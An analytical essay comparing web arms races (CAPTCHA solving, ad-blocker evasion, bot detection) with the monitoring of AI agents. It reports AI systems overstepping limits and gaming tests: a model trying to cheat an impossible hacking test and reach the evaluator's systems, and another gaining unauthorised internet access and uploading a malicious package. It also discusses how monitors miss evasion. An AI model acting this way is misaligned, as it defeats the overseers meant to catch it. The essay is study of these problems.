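# What Detector-Evader Arms Races on the Web Teach About Monitoring AI Agents

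## Detectors, evaders and the monitoring of AI agents

For about 25 years, website operators, makers of browser extensions and game companies have tried to recognise software that its users would rather keep hidden. Four of these contests have left a long public record. CAPTCHA tests ask website visitors to do something easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters. Ad blockers remove advertisements from web pages, and publishers try to detect the visitors who use them. Bot detection services sort a website's visitors into people and automated programs, or bots. Anti-cheat software looks for programs that give players an unfair advantage in online games.

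The companies that build AI agents now have a related problem. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Developers use monitors to detect when an agent does something it should not, but the monitors sometimes miss it. The older contests are evidence about how long such defences last and why they fail, though they only partly resemble the monitoring of agents.

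### The detection loop

A detector is a system that sorts activity into allowed and unwanted, using the evidence available to it. An evader is a person or program that changes its behaviour or appearance so that the detector misclassifies it. The detector collects evidence, such as mouse movements or the list of fonts on a visitor's computer, turns it into a score, and acts on the score by blocking the visitor, showing a puzzle or banning a player from a game. The action usually gives the evader useful information. A bot operator whose program suddenly stops receiving pages knows that something about the program exposed it, changes a detail and tries again. If the change works, the detector's owner has to notice and revise the detector, and the cycle repeats.

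Spam filters learned to recognise the text of junk mail, so spammers moved the text into images. When filters began to read images, spammers added random noise to them. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, uses this history to illustrate what it calls a reactive arms race, in which each side learns only from what the other has already done.

*Facebook Immune System*, by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the real-time checks that protected the site's users from phishing, fraud and spam. It divides the cycle of attack and defense into four phases according to who has the upper hand: attack, detect, defense and mutate. During "attack", the attacker works freely and unnoticed. During "detect", the defender has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response. During "defense", the attack no longer works. "Mutate" begins when the attacker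 realises this and looks for a way round. Zeltser's *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* redraws and explains the model.

The attacker controls the attack and detect phases and the defender controls the other two, so the defender gains by responding sooner and by keeping the attacker unaware of the response for longer. Stein (2011) stresses response time in conference slides that plot one phishing attack, in thousands of messages an hour, over about twenty hours. A fix that arrived the following week would be too late to stop such an attack. The exposure window is the time from when an evader beats a detector until the detector works again.

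### Misses, false alarms and privilege

Suppose a website receives 1,000 visits in an hour, 900 from people and 100 from bots. Its detector flags 70 of the bots and, by mistake, 9 of the people. The miss rate is the share of unwanted cases that the detector lets through, which here is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, which is 9 out of 900, or 1%. A single accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate. This detector classifies 961 of the 1,000 visits correctly, an accuracy of 96.1%, even though it lets in 30% of the bots.

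The owner can usually trade one error for the other by flagging at a lower score, which catches more bots but also annoys more people. How far the owner can trust a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of visits that come from bots.

False alarms can also help an attacker. Schneier's *The Commercial Speech Arms Race* (2009) gives the example of Google's system for shutting out advertisers who inflated their revenue by clicking on the ads on their own pages. People built bots to click on their competitors' ads, hoping that Google would throw the competitors out. Schneier observes more broadly that automation gives attackers the same economies of scale as defenders.

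Suppose the detector in the example is a script that the website sends with the page. The script runs in the visitor's browser and gets most of its information about the machine from that browser, so whoever controls the browser can change that information. A program's privilege level is how much of a computer it may read and change, and a program at a higher level can deceive one at a lower level. Moving the detector from the visitor's machine (the client side) to the website's own computers (the server side) puts it out of the visitor's reach, but there it receives only what the visitor's machine sends.

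### The four contests

| Contest | Who detects | Who evades | Whose machine the detector runs on | What a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA tests | Website operators | People who run bots | The visitor's machine shows the test; the operator's or a supplier's server judges the answer | Spam and fake accounts |
| Ad blocking: finding ads | Users, through their ad blockers | Publishers and advertisers | The user's | The user sees an ad |
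| Ad blocking: finding blockers | Publishers | Users of ad blockers | The user's, through a script in the page | The publisher earns nothing from the visit |
| Bot detection | Website operators, often through a specialist service | People who run bots | A script on the visitor's machine gathers evidence; a server decides | Advertisers pay for views by nobody; thieves get into accounts |
| Anti-cheat software | Game companies | Cheating players and the sellers of cheats | The player's, with further checks on the company's servers | Honest players lose unfairly, and some leave |

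Ad blocking takes up two rows because both sides have detectors. The blocker looks for ads, traditionally with a filter list (a public list of known ad locations). The publisher's script looks for the blocker, for instance by checking whether the ads loaded properly. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, describe the two as "mutually hostile pieces of code executing in a shared environment". Each side is therefore a detector in one contest and an evader in the other, and a publisher that gets better at hiding ads does not thereby get better at finding blockers.

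Storey and colleagues also disputed the common assumption that the escalation would go on forever. They argued that users had a lasting advantage because blockers run at a higher privilege level than the scripts on a page. The argument depends on users controlling their browsers, and the researchers admitted that a browser maker that makes its money from advertising might not cooperate.

In impression fraud, a publisher buys bot visits to charge advertisers for ads that no human saw. The same publisher may install a bot detector to reassure those advertisers, while hoping that it fails to catch the bots.

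### What a monitor of an AI agent is

A monitor is a detector applied to an AI agent. Monitors are now commonly language models that review the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Actions include the commands an agent runs and the messages it sends. The reasoning is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. It is useful to a monitor because training rewards a good final answer and mostly does not grade the reasoning directly. The reasoning can therefore contain what training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains. A monitor can also read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works.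 Developers can combine these sources of evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and ends with a human response.

Developers want monitors because they cannot guarantee that an agent will behave as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and set off a security alert when it wrote code and ran it on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Such monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). Monitorability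 is how well a monitor can tell what an AI system is doing from the available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that it depends on the agent as much as on the monitor, since some agents may have thoughts that are harder to understand than others. Nobody in the field promises a perfect monitor, and researchers have only begun to measure how far current ones fall short.

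### Three meanings of winning

People who argue about which side is winning one of these contests often define winning differently. For a detector, winning could mean stopping all evasion, keeping it at a level the detector's owner can tolerate, or making it take so much money or effort that most people give up.

Stopping everything is the hardest standard. A detector can meet it by flagging every visitor, so the standard is useful only when combined with a limit on false alarms. Few web defences need to meet it, because an ad that slips past a blocker only distracts the user for a moment. The standard matters more where one miss can do lasting damage. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the purpose of monitors as stopping an agent before it can cause harm. For an agent with access to a power grid, for example, a high average detection rate would offer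 little reassurance.

Keeping evasion tolerable depends mostly on how quickly a detector recovers. A spam filter that fails badly for an hour after each new trick and then works for a month may serve its users well enough. Measuring recovery requires following a detector over time, because a test on a single day could find it either failing or working.

Security researchers tend to aim for detectors that take a lot of effort to evade. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) recommends that designers simulate attacks on their own detector and fix the weaknesses before releasing it. It claims only that this makes each step of the arms race take longer, because the adversary has to spend more time, skill and resources finding a way through.

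Making evasion unprofitable can be enough to stop it. Suppose a fake account is worth ten cents to a spammer and getting past the detector costs twelve. The detector could have a 100% miss rate against anyone who pays the twelve cents and still put the spammer out of business. This reasoning holds only for evaders who weigh cost against profit. A teenager who cheats at a game for fun may not, and neither does someone who needs to succeed only once.

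### How researchers measure evasion, and what they cannot see

Computing a detector's miss rate requires knowing which cases were unwanted, independently of the detector's own verdicts. One solution is a trap website, or honey site. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, put several copies of a site under one domain name, each with a different random string in its address. They bought visits from 20 sellers of bot traffic, gave each seller its own address, and ignored any request that lacked one of the strings. A person or search engine that came across the domain would not know the strings, so every recorded visit came from a bot, and the researchers knew which seller had sent it.

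Between September and November 2023 the site received 507,080 requests. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, checked each one. DataDome caught 55.44% of them and missed 44.56%, while BotD caught 47.07% and missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two miss rates, as its table of results shows.) DataDome advertised an overall accuracy of 99% and BotD 99.5%.

These figures do not strictly contradict each other. The trap site received only bots from sellers who promised realistic traffic, whereas overall accuracy covers all visitors, most of whom may be easy to classify. If DataDome made no other errors, it could miss 44.56% of such bots and still be 99% accurate, provided they made up no more than about 2% of visits. But a customer can infer very little from the advertised accuracy about how many evasive bots get through. The trap site is limited too, because it samples only sellers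 who advertise in the market where the researchers shopped and, with no human visitors, cannot measure a false alarm rate.

EasyList is the most prominent public filter list for blocking ads. Its volunteers maintain it in the open, so the edit history shows when they added each rule and when they had to replace it. Researchers can use those dates to estimate how long a publisher's trick for evading the list worked. However, the history doesn't cover the time before someone noticed and reported an ad, and it leaves out ads that nobody reported.

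Prices are a third source of evidence. Sellers openly offer bot traffic, solved CAPTCHAs and game cheats, and if the price of getting past a detector jumps after an update, the update probably made evasion harder. But prices also change with wages and competition, and sellers may not deliver what they advertise. Of the 20 services that Venugopalan and colleagues paid, one got 97.12% of its visits past both DataDome and BotD, while another got 4.48% past DataDome and 0.02% past BotD.

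All of these methods leave out evasion that nobody noticed, and larger samples do not fix this. Venugopalan and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which covered 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites. That study treated a commercial detector's decisions as the truth about who was a bot, so it recorded any bot that fooled the detector as a person.

The same gap exists for AI agents. When AISI counted attempts to cheat in its hacking tests, it used a language model as the monitor and checked that monitor against cases that staff had found by hand. It calls the counts lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. An attempt that both the staff and the monitor missed would appear in neither the count nor the check. monika_j and Hobbhahn treat coverage as a separate claim for a developer to prove, meaning that monitors are running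 everywhere the company uses its agents. A monitor's miss rate doesn't account for agents working where no monitor is switched on.

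## CAPTCHA tests and the closing gap between people and machines

CAPTCHA tests are easier to measure than most detectors. A researcher can generate thousands of puzzles, knows the right answer to each, and can count how many a program solves. A program's solve rate is the test's miss rate against that program, and the share of people who fail is the test's false alarm rate. Published solve rates go back to 2002.

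### A task that people can do and programs cannot

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) used this story to explain why a website might want to admit only people. According to *Identifying humans* (Krzyzanowski, 2024), the search engine AltaVista had already built a test in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. The test asked visitors to type the characters in a distorted image.

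A CAPTCHA works only while some task is easy for most people and no available program does it well. Nobody can prove that a task will stay hard for programs because, as von Ahn and colleagues point out, the human brain is itself a kind of program and can pass the test. So they borrowed an approach from cryptographers, who cannot prove that factoring large numbers is hard but can state exactly which problem an attacker would have to solve.

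Under their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η could be turned into a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree it would be difficult to write one.

A small gap between β and η can be enough, because the website can repeat the test. A program that passes one puzzle in ten will pass two in a row only once in a hundred tries. People make mistakes too, so the website may have to set more puzzles and forgive a few errors. The number of puzzles it needs grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², so if the gap halves, each visitor has to do about four times as many.

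The researchers described the arrangement as win-win because either the test works and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it by solving a useful AI problem. They did not expect any one test to last, since most AI problems that people had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess, had eventually been solved. They thought this was tolerable because a CAPTCHA has to work only for the short time that a visitor takes to answer, unlike an encrypted message, which may need to stay secret for years and so can be threatened by future programs.

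A CAPTCHA protects a website only for a limited time, so the owner needs a replacement ready before it fails. A break can still be good news for the researchers who designed the test. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) describes how Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, asked the Carnegie Mellon group for help in September 2000 because bots were advertising in Yahoo's chat rooms and opening hundreds of free email accounts to send spam. When two computer vision researchers broke Yahoo's test two years later, Manuel Blum, whose group had designed it, said he was delighted. Manber was gracious but added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done".

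The argument also depends on attackers having to solve the AI problem, so von Ahn and colleagues ruled out tests that rely on secret code or a secret database. If a test asked whether a paragraph made sense and took its paragraphs from a secret book, anyone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI. Under these rules, only the random choice behind each new puzzle is hidden from the attacker.

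### From distorted words to street photographs

Yahoo's first test showed one distorted word against a cluttered background. An early program by Baird and Chew passed about 20% of the time, but it always solved the same puzzles, so Yahoo could have coped by removing them. In September 2002, Mori and Malik at Berkeley produced a program that passed more than 80% of the time and wasn't limited to a fixed set of puzzles. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) reported success rates of 92% on Yahoo's test and 33% on a harder version with overlapping words. They noted on their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that even a 33% success rate would make a test useless as a filter, since a bot can send thousands of requests.

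In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard proposed that people should pass a test more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01%. They then attacked six tests that websites were using, with success rates from 4.89% to 66.2%. One of the six was the test that Yahoo had introduced in August 2004, almost two years after Mori and Malik's result, to replace its broken one. The new test was weaker, at least against Chellapilla and Simard's methods, which solved it 45.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the old test.

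Seven years later the results were not much better. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tried a single tool on 15 tests from popular websites. They counted a test as broken if the tool passed it 1% of the time, a threshold a hundred times more lenient than the 0.01% target. The tool still broke 13 of the 15, and it passed five of those at least half the time. It did not break Google's own test or reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009. The news site Digg, whose test had failed, later moved to reCAPTCHA, according to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011). This was a sensible choice for Digg, but as more websites adopted the same strong test, a successful attack on it would leave more of them unprotected at once.

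*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network, built at Google, that read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. Google's researchers had developed it to read house numbers in street photographs, and it had already extracted close to 100 million of them for the company's maps. This is probably the best example of the win-win argument working as intended, because the method that defeated distorted text was useful for something else, and Google, which ran the test, was the first to find out that the method could break it.

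In 2014 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a grid of street photographs and ask the visitor to pick out, say, the traffic lights. The bet was that recognising objects in messy photographs was still something only people could do. In 2016 Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis solved these puzzles around 70% of the time, and by 2024 Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich had reached 100%, the rates given in Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*

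| Test | Start of the period | Published break | Solve rate | Time it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's first test | Yahoo asks for a test, September 2000 | September 2002 | Over 80%, later 92% | Less than 24 months |
| Yahoo's second test | Yahoo introduces it, August 2004 | Later in 2004 | 45.7% | Less than 5 months |
| reCAPTCHA's distorted text | It withstands the attack by Bursztein and colleagues, October 2011 | December 2013 | 99.8% | About 26 months from that attack |
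| reCAPTCHA's photograph grid | Google introduces it, 2014 | 2016 | About 70%, and 100% by 2024 | About 2 years |

Two years is a fair guess for how long a good test lasted, though four cases are too few to show whether tests were being broken faster over time. These estimates could be too high or too low. Spammers do not publish their results, so one may have beaten a test long before academics did. But turning a laboratory program into a spam business takes more work, so a test may still be of some use to a website after researchers have broken it. Distorted text as a whole lasted from 1997 to 2013, much longer than any single version, because designers could keep changing the distortion.

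### Paid human solvers

An attacker can get past a CAPTCHA without a program that solves it. Krzyzanowski describes "CAPTCHA farms", which use cheap human labour to answer the puzzles that bots run into. A person solves the puzzle, as the test requires, but the bot still gets in. The win-win argument does not cover this outcome, in which the website loses its protection and AI research gains nothing.

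Bursztein and colleagues list success rates for people hired to solve CAPTCHAs through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and through an underground solving service. On four of the tests, including eBay's, the rates were between 89% and 98%. On reCAPTCHA, which the researchers' software could not break in 2011, paid solvers still succeeded between 72% and 75% of the time. These estimates are optimistic because the researchers did not have the true answers.

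Hired labour also limits how much a puzzle can cost an attacker. Chellapilla and Simard based their 0.01% target on the cost of one automated attempt divided by the cost of having a person solve the puzzle. Suppose a person charges one cent per puzzle and an automated attempt costs a ten-thousandth of a cent. A program that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts then costs as much per solved puzzle as the person does. A better program would save the attacker money, but making the puzzle harder for programs would not raise the attacker's cost above one cent, because the attacker could go back to hiring people.

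Past that point, the website can raise the price only by making the puzzle slower for people, and honest visitors would lose the same amount of time. A price of one cent may still deter some spammers, but not someone breaking into a bank account.

### AI agents and the newer puzzles

By 2025 designers had moved to puzzles that involve several steps, such as dragging a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. In May of that year, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 20 types of these puzzles. It left out distorted text and plain image recognition because simple programs could already solve them. People passed 93.3% of the time. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40.0% of the time, and the others 25% or less. Each agent tried each type once, so 40% is about eight puzzles.

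Luo and colleagues read this as a sign of how far agents had to go, which is reasonable as a judgment of their capability. But for a website trying to keep bots out, a 40% solve rate was already a bad result, 4,000 times the target from 2004.

The agents improved quickly. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., February 2026), by several of the same researchers, reported that leading models now solved one of the older puzzle types every time and another, which they considered more complex, 80% to 90% of the time. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70.0%, while the weakest model averaged 9.4%.

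Scores varied a lot around the averages. Four of the eight models read every piece of distorted text correctly, but none scored above 55.5% at clicking icons in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 79.2% when the puzzle was on a cluttered web page, and to 62.0% on harder versions of five of the puzzle types.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives newer scores on 4,000 new puzzles of the 20 types used in Open CaptchaWorld. Two people averaged 94.1%, and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A much smaller open model scored 11.4% at first, and 71.7% after the researchers trained it on puzzles of the same types. Most of its early failures happened because it did not press the submit button. So a very low score from an untrained model is weak evidence that a task is out of reach.

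The two sets share their puzzle types, so comparing them shows roughly how much harder it has become for websites to tell people from bots. At the May 2025 averages, a website that wanted to admit at least 90% of people and at most 1% of bots could give each visitor eight puzzles and require seven right answers. At the September 2026 averages, with the trained model as the bot, it would have to give 37 and require 33, which is more than any website could ask of its visitors. The calculation assumes, wrongly, that all puzzles are equally hard and that attempts are independent. A sensible website would also use only the types that programs still find difficult. Four types accounted for about three-fifths of the remaining gap between people and the trained model.

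Liu and colleagues took this approach and designed 27 new types of puzzle around things that agents do badly. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, and the best agent solved 5.9%. Some of this gap comes from how the puzzles were chosen. The team tried each candidate type on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, and kept only the types that it solved less than 30% of the time. The scores also cover models from around the end of 2025, so a website can't use them to predict how long the gap will last.

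Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks on their puzzles would be prohibitively expensive. Testing GPT-5.2, the model with the best score, cost about $3,122. But an attacker could use Gemini 3 Flash instead, which solved 3.2% of the puzzles for a total of $6.50, or less than 50 cents per puzzle solved. Hiring people would probably be cheaper still. The human volunteers took 31 seconds on average, so at an assumed wage of $3 an hour, the labour would cost less than three cents per puzzle, regardless of how badly the agents did.

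Replacing puzzles more often may not delay solvers much either. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study in which the operator changed its images once a month for a simulated year, and a solver that learned from use recovered every time.

CAPTCHA puzzles can still hold up a very capable agent. In 2026 Anthropic published the transcript of a hacking test in which its Mythos 5 model had gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. The agent set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and had more trouble with the CAPTCHA required to register an account than with writing the package. Hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages were about the CAPTCHA, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). An account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*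 (Schneier, 2026) describes the model trying to find the one shape that did not match the others, and going over the same images for so long that the challenge expired.

This does not contradict the benchmark results, since a model can average 90% and still get stuck on one type of puzzle. The agent also uploaded its package in the end, although getting past the CAPTCHA took a great deal of effort.

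### From puzzles to hidden scoring

Google had begun to rely less on puzzles in 2014, the year after a program built by its staff read reCAPTCHA's text with 99.8% accuracy. The new version asked visitors to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot". Ticking a box is no harder for a program than for a person, so the real test ran in the background. Google analysed signals such as mouse movements, cookies and the visitor's internet address, and showed a puzzle only if the result was unclear. Krzyzanowski explains that a later version also hid the box. Several current services, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, show no puzzle.

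With this change Google gave up the original idea of a CAPTCHA, which was to set a task that people can do and programs cannot. The hidden score behind the tick box measures how closely a visitor resembles the people who normally use the site, and a program can in principle learn to resemble them. A person with unusual habits or an unusual browser may look suspicious.

Hidden scoring also breaks the rule against secrecy that von Ahn and colleagues set in 2003, because it works better if attackers do not know which signals the operator checks or how much each one counts. When someone beats it, the result is probably a better imitation of a web user, which is much less useful to AI research than a program that can read house numbers.

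In return, websites got a check harder to pass than the puzzles had become. Plesner told Live Science that many of the protections his team met depended on how they solved a puzzle rather than on whether they could. In one part of their study, Song and colleagues counted a right answer only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with the intended way of solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 88.0% to 23.8%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45.0%.

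I would not expect those scores to stay low.

Song and colleagues tested general-purpose models without special training for this check, and the small model in CaptchaArena improved from 11.4% to 71.7% after practice. Even a 45% solve rate is far too high for a website that relies on the check alone. Live Science reports that earlier in 2026 Ng Chong, of the United Nations University, built a tool that sometimes got past reCAPTCHA v2 without being given a puzzle. When the tool looked suspicious, reCAPTCHA fell back on the photograph grid, which the tool solved within a few tries.

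## Ad blocking and the control of the browser

Websites use CAPTCHAs and hidden scores to examine visitors, while visitors use ad blockers to examine websites. An ad blocker runs on the visitor's own computer, where the website has little power over it. If control of the machine decides these contests, ad blockers should be winning against websites.

### How a filter list works

To show a page, a browser sends separate requests for its text, pictures, scripts and ads. An ad blocker compares each request with a filter list and drops the ones that match. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that one such list, EasyList, had grown to 71,217 rules. About 47% of the rules block requests, another 44% hide parts of a page that the browser has already received, and the remaining 9% are exceptions that let through something useful that a broader rule would block.

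The rules match web addresses and labels in the page's code. Readers see neither, so a publisher can change them without spoiling the page. In August 2016, Facebook made the code around its ads so similar to the code around ordinary posts that filter lists could not separate them. A few days later EasyList's editors found a remaining difference and wrote a new rule, and Facebook changed its code again. In 2017 Adblock Plus, the most popular blocker, still could not remove ads from Facebook's news feed. Storey and colleagues report that the change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, about $1 billion a year, while people were using the desktop site less.

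### Three races instead of one

Storey and colleagues describe the contest between a user and a website as a set of four states. In state 1 the user sees ads. In state 2 the blocker removes the ads and the website does not know. In state 3 the website has detected the blocker, so it can ask the user to turn it off or refuse to show the page. In state 4 the user's software has also disabled the script that detects blockers. States 2 and 4 are successes for the user, and states 1 and 3 for the website. Six moves connect them:

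| What the two sides contest | The user's move | The website's move |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the blocker can find the ads | Block the ads (state 1 to 2) | Disguise the ads (2 to 1) |
| Whether the website can find the blocker | Hide the blocker (3 to 2) | Detect the blocker (2 to 3) |
| Whether the blocker can find the detection script | Disable the script (3 to 4) | Disguise the script (4 to 3) |

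The escalation ends at state 4 because an extension can rewrite a script on the page, but not vice versa. A website can disguise its script better, but it cannot start a fourth race.

Blockers at the time responded to every setback by improving the filter list, although a better list of ads does not hide the blocker. Storey and colleagues argued that users could get ahead in all three races, mainly because blockers have a higher privilege level and laws require ads to be recognisable.

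### Hiding the blocker

To catch a blocker, publishers often plant a decoy ad and check whether it disappears. Estimates of how many websites look for ad blockers run from under 1% to about 30%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Mughees, Qian and Shafiq (2017), in *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild*, loaded the 100,000 most popular websites with and without a blocker and counted only those that visibly changed the page in response, for example by showing a warning. They found 686, or 0.7%. Drazner, Jonker and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers*, set this figure beside two others. One comes from a search of the top 5,000 websites for detection scripts from outside suppliers, whether or not visitors could see any effect, which found them on 6.7%. The other comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared how each website's code ran with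 and without a blocker and put the share at 30.5%. Their method also catches websites that quietly record the blocker or switch to different ads. (Drazner and colleagues give Zhu's sample as the top 5,000 websites, but a later paper gives it as the top 10,000.)

The size of the sample also matters, because popular websites check for ad blockers more often. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) tested a list of rules against detection scripts and found matches on 8.7% of the top 5,000 websites but on 5.0% of the top 100,000. So the 0.7% is a fair guide to how often people encounter a warning or a wall, while the 30.5% is closer to the share of popular websites that can detect which visitors block ads.

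To test the privilege argument, Storey and colleagues built a blocker that controlled what scripts on the page could learn about it. They tried it on 50 websites where they had confirmed the use of ad-blocker detection. It blocked the ads on all 50, and none of the websites detected it. A script could still have detected that some extension had altered the page, but not that the extension was an ad blocker.

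This is good evidence that privilege helps, but the operators of those websites had not had a chance to respond to the new blocker. The advantage is also limited to the user's machine. If a blocker refuses to fetch an ad, the server can detect the missing request, so a hidden blocker has to download every ad and cover it up. That works for users who only want a tidier page, but does little for those who want security, speed or privacy. In a survey cited by Iqbal and colleagues, 43% of users had installed a blocker because of intrusive or excessive ads, 30% to avoid malicious software, 16% for faster pages and 6% for privacy.

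Disabling the detection scripts worked on all 50 websites as well. But the websites used 40 different ways of detecting blockers, and the researchers had to write a rule for each website by hand. They concluded that hiding the blocker gave users a better chance than trying to disable every script.

### Ads that people can recognise

Privilege is less useful in the race over finding ads, because a blocker with complete control of a page still has to know which parts of it are ads. To identify them, Storey and colleagues relied on American and European rules that require ads to be recognisable to people as ads. A publisher can disguise an ad's address and code but must leave some visible sign, such as the word "Sponsored" or the advertising industry's small AdChoices icon. A "perceptual" ad blocker looks for those signs, much as a person would.

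Their prototype recognised all 50 Facebook ads in one test. On news websites it found 208 of 212 ads that carried the AdChoices icon (a miss rate of 1.9%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 241 other items (a false alarm rate of 1.2%). These rates leave out ads without the icon. In a separate sample of 173 ads from news websites, 37 had no disclosure, so even a blocker that read every disclosure would have missed 21% of the ads. The researchers expected that share to fall as the industry matured.

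*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook kept evading uBlock Origin, another popular blocker, by complicating the code behind its "Sponsored" disclosures. People still saw the same word, but the blocker could not find it in the code. A blocker can avoid this problem only if it ignores the code and judges the page as it appears on the screen.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested seven ad detectors that classify images, including several neural networks and two detectors used in Storey's prototype. They altered ads, disclosure icons and ordinary content too slightly for a person to notice, and achieved success rates of 100% against all seven. Some alterations made a detector miss an ad, and others made it flag something that was not an ad.

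This undermines the legal argument more than a high miss rate alone would. Storey and colleagues had expected publishers to try changing how ads looked, but thought this would hurt publishers because the changes would distract every visitor. An alteration that nobody can see doesn't distract visitors. It also seems to comply with disclosure rules, which concern what people, not software, can recognise. The law therefore helps a blocker only to the extent that the blocker identifies ads by what people can see.

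Tramèr and colleagues judged that the new race "likely disfavors ad-blockers". A publisher can download the blocker, study it for as long as necessary and prepare an ad that gets past it. The blocker has to classify that ad almost instantly, while the page loads. The blocker has its privilege because it runs on the user's machine, which also means that every publisher can get a copy of the detector and test ads against it.

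False alarms were also a danger, because anyone who could fool the blocker could use its power over the page. In one demonstration, a Facebook user could post a picture that made the blocker hide somebody else's post.

These were laboratory attacks, and most ad blockers at the time did not rely on image recognition. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning might one day match human perception, in which case Storey's argument would regain much of its strength.

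### The work of keeping up

A detector can also lose because its owners run out of time to maintain it. Storey and colleagues compared how the work of maintaining different ad blockers grows with the web. A filter list needs rules for individual websites and for the ad scripts that many websites share, so the work grows with the number of websites plus the number of scripts. A perceptual blocker needs a module for each disclosure standard, so the work grows with the number of standards, and a thousand new websites that use an existing standard add no work.

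In 2015 EasyList's editors made about 8,000 sets of changes, adding some 21,600 rules and removing about 10,000. By comparison, the perceptual blocker's AdChoices module took only 28 lines of code and its Facebook module 63, on top of about 650 lines that they shared. Perceptual blocking would compare less favorably if every large publisher invented its own disclosure.

F matters more because the editors are cautious. A rule that blocks a script everywhere would save work, but *Blocked or Broken?* (Smith, Livshits and colleagues, 2022) explains that editors cannot predict which websites it would break. Editors therefore often write a narrow rule for one website, and the same script keeps running elsewhere.

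Neither F + T nor D accounts for how hard the other side is trying. Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* that EasyList had added 8,541 domains for a single advertising network, PopAds, since September 2016. Counted as one ad script, PopAds should have taken little work. Similarly, D could stay very small while publishers kept producing new alterations of the kind Tramèr and colleagues tested, and each round would take up the developers' time.

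### How fast rules fail and editors respond

Drazner and colleagues checked the 5,000 most popular websites every day for 120 days in 2017 to see whether EasyList's rules still matched anything. Among rules that matched at least once, the share that matched on a given day fell by about 0.13 percentage points a day, or roughly 10 points in 75 days. When they included exception rules, the loss was about 0.2 points a day.

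The decline seemed to stop after day 75, but this is weak evidence that rules stabilize with age. EasyList had added a large batch of rules on day 45 of the study, so the researchers could follow that batch for only 75 days. After that, the average covers a different and much smaller set of rules. Drazner and colleagues attribute the break to their method.

It is also unclear how much of the decline was evasion. A rule stops matching when a publisher disguises an ad, but also when a website changes its design or its ad supplier. Snyder and colleagues tried to tell these apart by tracking files. If the same file turned up at a new address soon after EasyList blocked it, somebody had probably moved it on purpose. They saw files move to a different domain 1,612 times in 74 days, but found no general reaction among advertisers. Their method would have missed an ad whose file had also changed,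 and it ignored files smaller than 50 kilobytes, so there was probably more evasion than they detected.

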